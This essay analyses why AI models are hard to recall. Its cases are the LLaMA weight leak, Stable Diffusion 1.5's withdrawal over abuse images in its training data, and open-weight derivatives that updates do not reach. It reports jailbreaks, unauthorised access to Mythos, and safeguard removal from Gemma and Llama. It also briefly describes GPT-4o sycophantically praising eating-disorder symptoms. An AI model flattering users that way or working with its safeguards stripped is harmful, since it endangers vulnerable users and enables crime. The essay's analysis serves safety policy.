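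Shutting a model down disrupts the people who depend on it, so providers have more reason to hesitate as more people do. The disruption is smaller when the provider can fall back on an earlier version, as OpenAI did, or block only some requests. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One proposed criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. Anthropic has committed to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid.

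Nothing a provider does to its servers affects the answers people already have. While GPT-4o was at its most sycophantic, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked it to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and it did, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Someone with a real eating disorder who got a reply like that before the rollback would still have had it afterwards. The exploit code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers was already in their report when Anthropic switched the model off. That code was probably harmless, since weaker models could write it too, but Anthropic could not have recalled more dangerous code either. A provider's logs may show who received an answer, but not what they did with it.

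Saved answers can also be used to train another model, a process called distillation. Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities this way. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks access from inside China. If the suspicion was correct, the shutdown could have stopped the group from collecting more answers but would not have removed those it had already saved.

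Unauthorised users had already gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April 2026, using information from a data breach. A provider can lock out such intruders because they send requests to its servers, but it cannot lock out someone who has copied the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

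## The LLaMA leak of 2023: weights taken without permission

Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had meant only for researchers, about a week after announcing it. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on February 24, offered all four under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta reviewed applications case by case to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Successful applicants received the files themselves, so Meta could refuse access only before approving them.

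On Friday, March 3, someone posted a BitTorrent link to LLaMA's weights on the message board 4chan. Somebody then proposed adding the link to the model's official GitHub page, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted as mocking the application process. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

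### What the takedowns removed

Meta had given approved researchers personal download links, and whoever made the torrent seems to have accidentally included theirs. An AI researcher noticed that this link still worked and was several times faster than the torrent. The GitHub user shawwn then published *llama-dl*, a repository with a script that used the link to download all four model sizes, 219 gigabytes, in 98 minutes. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours after the script appeared. Shawwn then put the files on other storage and changed the script to download them from there.

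Meta may have been able to tell from the link whose copy had leaked. That could help it punish someone, but not find the people who had since downloaded the files.

On March 6 Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and the site complied. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading them, Vice reported. Two weeks later Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl on copyright grounds. Meta's agent had looked at some of the repository's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) and believed that most or all of them infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

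The high completion rate is misleading because the repositories contained a script for downloading LLaMA, not LLaMA itself. Removing them made the weights harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the copies on people's own drives.

Even the removal from GitHub may not have lasted, since llama-dl seems to have come back online at some point, though it is unclear how. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a user who thinks a copyright takedown was a mistake can contest it, and that GitHub then restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, because a training process, not a person, produces them.

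### Three weeks of building on LLaMA

Developers adapted LLaMA quickly. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software for running the model on ordinary computers. Willison (2023) noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that rounding the weights shrinks the smallest LLaMA to about 4 gigabytes. On March 11 someone ran that version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, at ten seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Willison reported that it was running on a phone two days later at 26 seconds per token, and that by March 14 an older phone needed one second per token.

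LLaMA was awkward to use at first because it had learned only to continue text. When asked a question, it might add another question instead of answering. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University fixed much of this for less than $600. They paid under $500 to have an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours for under $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's answer 89 times. The test was small and the judges had built Alpaca themselves, but the model was clearly good for its price.

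The Stanford team disabled its public demo of Alpaca on March 21, about a week after launching it, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the source code stayed public. The team also held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. But anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could use the published examples and code to make a very similar model for about $100. Taori and colleagues had considered this sort of risk, and thought that publishing the data, code and weights would add little danger once people knew the simple recipe.

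Vicuna followed on March 30. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how the group, mostly students at American universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The fine-tuning took one day on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and cost around $300. Meta had used 135,000 GPU-hours to train the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, roughly 700 times as many. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's total. LMSYS called the evaluation "non-scientific", and GPT-4 was not a good judge of coding or maths. Unlike the Stanford team, the group released Vicuna's weights.

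The leak may not have caused all of this progress, since university researchers could apply to Meta for LLaMA, and both teams said they were bound by its noncommercial licence. The leak mattered more for people whom Meta would have refused or who never applied. *Runaway LLaMA* observed that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly complained that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

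### The senators' letter and Llama 2

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nine questions. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, and what it had done since to track copies, including any takedown notices. Perhaps the most useful question was whether Meta had considered keeping LLaMA on its own servers and letting researchers use it there. That would have limited what researchers could study, but Meta could have cut off anyone who abused the model.

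The senators' letter offered thin evidence of harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The model would also write a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. A fraudster can write that note without help, so the added risk is probably that a model can produce many more of them. The senators acknowledged that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen", and that open models can help research and competition. Even so, VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that some experts considered the letter a threat to open-source AI.

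The researcher behind llama-dl, shawwn, had already argued that the danger was small. People had called a much smaller model dangerous in 2019, shawwn wrote, and four years later nobody cared about it. Asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, shawwn answered, "No, but we're not there yet." So far this seems right about LLaMA, which is now far behind the best models that anyone can download. The argument is less reassuring about the leak of a model dangerous enough to fit the nuclear comparison.

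Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights and a licence that allowed many commercial uses. It later published the weights of Llama 3 and Llama 4. The leak may have made these releases easier to justify internally, but Meta had favoured openness before the leak, so its effect is hard to judge. In 2026, Meta's developer site lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the newer Muse models, including Muse Glimmer, which also has open weights.

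### NovelAI and miqu

A commercial model had leaked before LLaMA. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and took its source code and image model. The files soon spread by torrent. Hobbyists merged the leaked model into others, so some of its capabilities survived in derivatives with different names.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded "miqu", a compressed model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Instead of demanding its removal, he jokingly suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. This was probably wise, because others had already copied the file, the model was no longer Mistral's best, and a takedown would mostly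 have drawn attention to it.

Only NovelAI's leak required a break-in. The miqu leak came from someone whose employer had received the weights legitimately, and the LLaMA leak probably did too, given the personal link in the torrent. Each additional recipient can leak the files, either carelessly or maliciously.

### Why removing 99% of copies may not be enough

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer searches for leaked copies in rounds. Each round removes a share *r* of them, and every copy that survives becomes *k* copies before the next round. The total is therefore multiplied by (1 − *r*)*k* each time, and it falls only if

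(1 − *r*)*k* < 1.

If the developer removes 90% of copies, the total falls as long as each surviving copy becomes fewer than 10 before the next removal. If the developer removes 99%, the limit is 100. If there are 1,000 copies, the developer removes 99% of them, and each of the 10 survivors becomes 200, the next round starts with 2,000 copies. The round after that starts with 4,000, even though the developer removes 99% every time. Defective heaters don't multiply, so even a poor recall reduces the danger.

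These numbers are invented, but a *k* of 200 is not absurd for something popular. GitHub users made about 400 forks of llama-dl in a little over two weeks. But a script is much easier to copy than 219 gigabytes of weights, so the weights probably spread more slowly.

The formula overstates the developer's chances because it treats every copy as equally easy to find. Suppose takedowns reach only public copies, and people upload 10 more from private drives between rounds. If *r* is 99% and *k* is 50, the number of public copies would halve each round without those uploads. With them, it settles at 20 instead of falling to zero, because takedowns then remove only as many copies as people add.

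But takedowns can lower *k* as well as remove copies. Someone who is just curious about a model may give up after a few dead links. Demand also falls when a better model comes out, so the number of LLaMA copies has probably shrunk since 2023. Lower demand does not help with a copy that someone keeps for a particular harmful purpose.

Weights can be impossible to recall even when the developer released them voluntarily. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it because the model had not undergone a safety test, but several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

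### Leaked access to Mythos

Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not obtain the model itself, despite headlines saying it had leaked. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly used Mythos continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

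As far as is known, nobody in the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still lock the group out. It is unclear when Anthropic did so, and the group had reportedly been using the model since launch day. This kind of leak can therefore also do damage before anyone stops it.

David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to Mythos, and thousands of their staff could probably use it. That is plausible, but he also concluded that China must already have breached the model, and a breach by a chat group doesn't show that.

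No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who wants to use a model has no reason to post it on 4chan, and the developer may not notice the theft.

### Securing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. It recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, harden the software through which staff use the weights, and prepare for attacks by insiders as well as outside hackers. Meta could hardly have followed this advice while sending LLaMA's weights to outside researchers.

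A company that keeps its weights private can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. The llama-dl script ran at about 40 megabytes per second. At a thousandth of that speed, downloading the same 219 gigabytes would take 68 days, giving the company much more time to notice. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, along with more than 100 other security measures for its most capable model at the time. The company aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated states.

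Securing model weights is no longer entirely voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law requires a particular RAND security level. The highest of RAND's five levels is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and RAND's researchers thought reaching it would take years and require government help.

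## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a model its publisher took down

The New York company Runway released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and took them down two years later, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse images in the model's training data. Runway's public statement did not mention the abuse images. The takedown is probably the closest anyone has come to recalling an open-weight model, but it did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

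Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures from written descriptions and can run on a modest computer. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, its developers trained the weights of version 1.2 for another 595,000 steps on selected images from LAION, a project that indexes pictures on the web.

Stability AI, which had worked with Runway on Stable Diffusion, made the first attempt to get the model removed, over intellectual property rather than safety. It told Hugging Face that the release was a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, as the Hugging Face discussion thread *Legal issue(s)* records.

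### Abuse images in the training data

The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of more than 5.8 billion captioned links to images on the public web. It does not include the images themselves, so developers who train on it must download them from the sites that host them. The non-profit LAION compiled the list using automated filters meant to exclude illegal material.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the dataset in September 2023. Another researcher had seen suspicious keywords in the captions and tipped him off, Fortune (2023) reported. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material):

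- PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, reduces each image to a fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
- Cryptographic hashes are stricter fingerprints that match only exact copies of a known file.
- Nearest-neighbour queries look for entries that resemble those already found.
- Machine-learning classifiers estimate whether an image is likely to show abuse, even if nobody has catalogued it.

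The researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed those it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the study examined more than 32 million entries, only about half of one per cent of the dataset, and its researchers considered the validated number "a significant undercount".

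LAION disputes the higher estimates. LAION (2024) compared the full dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. It calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable only for images the organisations already knew about, since an uncatalogued image would not match anything on their lists. Links that were dead in 2024 are also weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, because they may have worked when developers were downloading images in 2022.

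These counts don't measure how much the abuse images affected Stable Diffusion, whose developers used only parts of LAION-5B. Thiel's report said the images probably had some influence on what the model produces, but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can also combine what it has learned separately about sex and about children. The researchers were more worried about repeated copies of the same image, which could teach the model to reproduce a particular victim.

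The child-safety organisation Thorn also thought this ability to combine concepts was important. In a 2024 Partnership on AI case study, it called Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a uniquely high risk", partly because the training data contained abuse images and partly because the data mixed explicit pictures of adults with ordinary pictures of children. If Thorn is right, deleting every known abuse image from the dataset and retraining the model would have reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

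### Recalling the dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on December 19, 2023. It complains that it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. It says an earlier warning would have let it act sooner. The complaint is reasonable, but LAION already had some warning. 404 Media found public chats from 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that such material had got into their data.

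LAION also urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. This was closer to a recall than anything that later happened to the model. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data.

Eight months later, LAION released a cleaned dataset called Re-LAION-5B. Publishing the 2,236 links for people to delete would have given everyone a directory of abuse images, so LAION hid them among about 65 million removed entries, nearly all of them harmless or at least legal. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries missing from the new one without learning which links led to abuse images. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most of the pornography, which partly addresses Thorn's concern about mixing adult and child images.

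This fix was well designed, but nobody knows how many people used it. Someone who wanted the abuse images would not use it, though a university with lawyers presumably would.

One remedy did not depend on the dataset's holders. When a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy of LAION-5B, including copies whose owners are unknown. Thiel's team reported the addresses it found so that websites could delete the images. Deletion does not remove copies of the images that people have already downloaded, and it requires the websites to act. LAION found it worrying that about a thousand links to already known material still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

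Neither remedy changes a trained model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images without accessing LAION-5B, so it works the same whether or not the dataset still exists.

### Withdrawing the model

Thiel's report therefore also recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). A Forbes article in the AI Incident Database describes a narrower demand to retire models built on version 1.5 that lack proper safeguards. The phrase "where feasible" implies that some copies would stay available.

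Runway left the model on Hugging Face for another eight months. It removed the page on August 29, 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset, and called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available. The timing suggests outside pressure played a part, though Runway may also have wanted to clear out old models.

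A recall notice is supposed to tell owners about the danger, but a company that used Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a product could have read Runway's explanation and concluded that the model was merely old. Runway does not appear to have asked anyone to delete their copies, or to have asked Hugging Face to remove other people's copies, as Meta did with LLaMA.

Other users soon uploaded copies of the 2022 model to the same site. In November 2025, more than a year after the removal, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for one of these copies, a figure that normally covers the previous month. Casper and colleagues give a similar monthly figure, just over 3 million, for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. No comparable 2026 count for the copy seems to be public.

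Download counts don't show how many people use the model, however, because a server that fetches it at every start can add hundreds of downloads. Most users probably want the model for ordinary pictures. It is hard to say whether demand would have been higher if Runway had left its page up. The removal may have discouraged some businesses that only want software with an official publisher, but it clearly did not make the model hard to find.

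### The derivatives

By 2024, the derivatives were probably a bigger problem than the model itself. In November of that year, Thorn reported that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult pornography were still the most popular way of making abuse imagery in the dark-web communities it studied. Some offenders had also trained versions on real abuse images. These models could have been dangerous even if LAION-5B had been clean, because their makers added the missing material themselves.

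Most derivatives are made for purposes other than sexual content or imitating real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 4.4 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, and about 9% of these were for models meant for sexual content. On another hosting site, models that imitate real people accounted for 8.5% of nearly 9 million total downloads. The study classified 810 of these models by apparent gender, and 95% depicted women. Recalling every derivative would therefore have removed many harmless models along with a minority of harmful ones.

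*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models whose advertised uses break the rules of at least one major hosting site. Of the 22,135 that named their base model, 4,812 used one of the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. This shows that people were still sharing derivatives of Stable Diffusion in 2026, but it is not a count of illegal models, because the sites' rules also cover legal pornography and copyright infringement. Some models remained available through other sites after their original host banned them.

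About 95% of the models in that collection were small add-on files, which work only with a full model. This makes a recall easier in principle, because add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be useless if every copy of it disappeared. But it also makes the surviving copies more valuable, because anyone who keeps one can use all the add-ons that other people have made for it.

Even a complete recall of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have left substitutes available. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined add-ons for a newer open-weight image model that did not depend on Stable Diffusion. It found that 44% of these add-ons in December 2024 were meant to imitate identifiable people.

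### What the abuse figures measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and works to get it removed, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. That was 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives an earlier total of 8,029 for 2025, but that total includes videos, so it is not comparable with the 2026 figure, which covers only still images.

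The images seem to be getting less severe, based on the numbers in Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), although this Dutch report on the new figures claims that they are getting more severe. The least severe of the three legal categories made up 88% of the images in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in 2025. If last year's percentage refers to the same kind of images, the two more serious categories contained roughly 1,700 images in all of 2025 and 753 in the first half of 2026, so the growth was entirely in the least severe category. Images in that category are still illegal and may show real children.

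Neither set of figures records which models made the images, and neither can show whether the increase came from open-weight models, from hosted services with poor safeguards, or from analysts finding more of what was already there. Both also miss anything that an offender makes at home and never shares. The rise does not prove that withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many images there would have been otherwise.

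The evidence about open models comes mostly from studies of the tools offenders use. Casper and colleagues, citing earlier IWF work among other sources, write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. This is good evidence that open models matter, but it can't be used to work out what share of the 6,310 images they produced.

Reports from victims, which do not depend on how hard analysts search, have also risen. Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images of children from appearing online, had received 420 reports of apparently faked or manipulated images by early October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal. It received 397 in all of 2025. The increase may be because more children have heard of the service.

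New images are also harder to remove than old ones. The fingerprint lists Thiel used can block an image only after someone has found and catalogued it, as the IWF told Metro. A model that anyone can run at home can produce images faster than analysts can add them to a list.

### Laws against making the tools

Lawmakers have started to regulate what people do with models like this one instead of trying to recall them. AI-generated abuse imagery was already illegal in the UK. The government has now made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create such imagery or to distribute such a model, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developing such a model carries a prison sentence of up to five years.

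The offence depends on what the model is designed to do. Someone who keeps an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw landscapes is probably not committing it, but someone who trains that copy to produce abuse imagery is. The offence therefore avoids the main drawback of a broad recall, which would punish both. It also applies to derivatives of any other model, so offenders gain nothing by switching to a newer one.

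Unlike a recall notice, a criminal law can give people who want to keep a harmful model a reason to delete it, though passing one does not locate or delete any copies. The threat of prison probably works best on hosting companies and on people who share these models under their own names. It will do less to deter someone who already owns illegal images and keeps the model on a private drive, or who lives where the law does not apply.

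The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since July, add bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery. The bans do not apply until December 2, 2026.

The AI Act mostly regulates companies and professional users, so private offenders will probably still fall under criminal law, where the EU is further behind. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was still calling on the EU to criminalise all AI-generated abuse material (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026).

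## Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss: altered copies that a fix does not reach

When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, it restored the old version for everyone in about a day. A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can only publish a better version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that such updates work only if downstream developers adopt them, and that nothing guarantees they will. Several of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

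### Why the repair is voluntary

If a developer learns that its model gives usable instructions for some crime, it can train the model to refuse, publish the result as version 2, and withdraw version 1. But people who already have a copy of version 1 decide for themselves whether to switch.

Many holders will switch anyway if version 2 is also more capable, so a developer can get more of them to switch by combining the repair with other improvements. But a company that has tested its product with version 1 may prefer to stay with that version, because a new one can behave in ways the company doesn't want. Other holders will never hear about the fault.

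Derivatives don't inherit the fix either. A derivative consists of version 1's weights plus its maker's changes, and the developer's fix is a separate set of changes to version 1. To combine the two, the maker would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning on version 2, which takes the original data, some computing power and a reason to do it. A student who uploaded a fine-tuned model two years ago and now has a job probably has no such reason. Repeating the fine-tuning can also weaken the fix. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally eroded a model's safeguards.

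Someone who uses a model to write malware has a reason to refuse a fix, unlike most owners of a car with a faulty airbag. If 990 of 1,000 holders install the fix and the other 10 are the only ones misusing the model, the completion rate is 99% but misuse doesn't fall. Real cases are probably less extreme, since some people misuse whatever version they have and wouldn't look for an older one.

Some faults do hurt the business that runs the model, such as bias against certain job applicants or a weakness that lets outsiders easily manipulate the model. Tse and colleagues worry that such faults will spread through the many products built on one model. Voluntary repair could work fairly well for these faults, provided the businesses find out about them.

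### The scale of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-120b*, the model has 117 billion weights, runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and has a licence that permits almost any use. One server is enough to fine-tune it. A copy of the page that a mirror site stored in March 2026 shows 4,624,125 downloads in the previous month, though many of these were probably repeat downloads by servers.

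If OpenAI had to repair the model, these repeated downloads might help. Software that downloads the model every time it starts would probably get replacement files posted on the same page, unless its owner had set it to use a particular version. The fix would not reach someone who downloaded the model once and runs it offline.

OpenAI therefore tried to find out before the release how dangerous other people could make the model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned internal versions to be as capable as possible in two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached "High", the level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. The company also found that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's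 level.

This suggests that the marginal risk was small but perhaps not zero. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on one test of practical biology knowledge, and that OpenAI's researchers concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. Their tests were also limited to the fine-tuning methods known in 2025, while people who keep the weights can try methods invented later.

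### Copies of copies

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the labels that uploaders attach to 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace which models came from which. One fairly small family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct offspring, of which 13 are compressed copies and 5 are fine-tuned versions. The other 128 members all descend from two of those fine-tuned versions. If IBM repaired the original, most of the family could inherit the repair only if the makers of those two models adopted it first, or if people further down started again from IBM's new version.

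The deepest lineages run to nearly 40 generations. Suppose each maker adopts a fix from the model they altered with probability *p*. A model *n* steps below the original then receives the fix with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 90%, a model four steps down has a 66% chance of getting the fix, and a model 39 steps down has a chance of less than 2%. Real makers probably adopt fixes much less often. If *p* is 50%, the chance after four steps is 6%.

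Warnings also fail to reach people who use altered copies. A developer would normally announce a fault in the model's documentation, but Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have documentation with text suggesting that software generated it automatically. Short documentation can still refer readers to the parent's page, but a warning that the developer later adds there will not appear on the derivatives' pages.

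The derivative also had a different licence from its parent in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and the changes tended to reduce restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. Gemma derivatives with a new licence most often had one of two standard licences that contain no such terms. Relabelling a model probably doesn't cancel Google's terms, but the next person to download it may never learn of them.

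Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so they missed private derivatives and any whose uploaders didn't name the parent model. They also compared the models' labels and documentation rather than their behavior, so their results can't be used to count how many descendants kept a particular fault.

Very long lineages also seem to account for a small share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads on the site. Only 7% of the downloads in this sample were of models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes.

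Companies and volunteers who repackage models probably matter more for repairs. They compress a developer's weights or convert them to a format that runs well on particular machines. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Their users don't get a developer's fix until the groups repackage it. But a developer can contact three groups much more easily than all of their users, so persuading the groups to repackage a fix might be the quickest way to spread it.

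### How long old versions stay in use

Old models remain popular by raw download counts. In Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate share, even when counting each user at most once a day for each model. The researchers attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading old models without really using them. One popular program, for instance, downloads a small old model as part of its automatic tests.

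They therefore measured popularity using only the downloads from each model's first year. This is sensible for studying trends, but it excludes later downloads, which are the evidence that matters most for a recall. A forgotten server that still downloads a faulty model from 2022 might be doing nothing or answering customers, and the download looks the same either way.

The one-year rule also measures age from when a model's page was created, so the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that users uploaded after Runway withdrew it counted as new. One of them ranked second, behind DeepSeek's R1, among models "created" in the following year, with 2.4% of downloads, and an archive copy had another 1.1%.

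Nobody seems to know how long people typically keep using an old version. A person who downloaded a model in 2023 and has used it every day since appears once in the download records, as does someone who deleted it after an hour.

### Copies without safeguards

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is quick and cheap. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times reprint of the Financial Times article, reports that the altered Gemma answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code to steal credit card details. The altered Llama answered questions that the original had refused. The tests show that the altered models would answer, but not that their answers would have helped a criminal.

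Releasing a version with better safeguards may not help for long. The developer of a tool that removes safeguards told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before launch. Meta declined to comment. Researchers are testing whether safeguards built in earlier, during training, last longer.

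In 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July. That figure includes models with other labels, so its difference from NPR's doesn't show growth during the year. The toolmaker, who presumably wants his software to look popular, claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others have downloaded 13 million times.

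*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher found 3.27 million public models on the site in November 2026. Even 6,500 models would be only about 0.2% of that total. The counts of altered models depend on how uploaders label their files, so they miss unlabeled ones and probably count some models several times, once for each compressed copy. They also miss models that people alter at home and don't share.

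Download counts are even harder to interpret because people can fake them. In spring 2026 someone uploaded malware disguised as an OpenAI model, and the page recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports suspicions that the uploader inflated the number to make the page look trustworthy.

A genuine download doesn't imply harm either. In a WXXI News report, Alice's chief executive said models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher said police might use them to simulate attacks. Some people use them to generate pornography. Evidence of more dangerous uses is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a safeguard-removal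 tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Developers can't see what people do with models on their own computers, so a lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that harm is rare.

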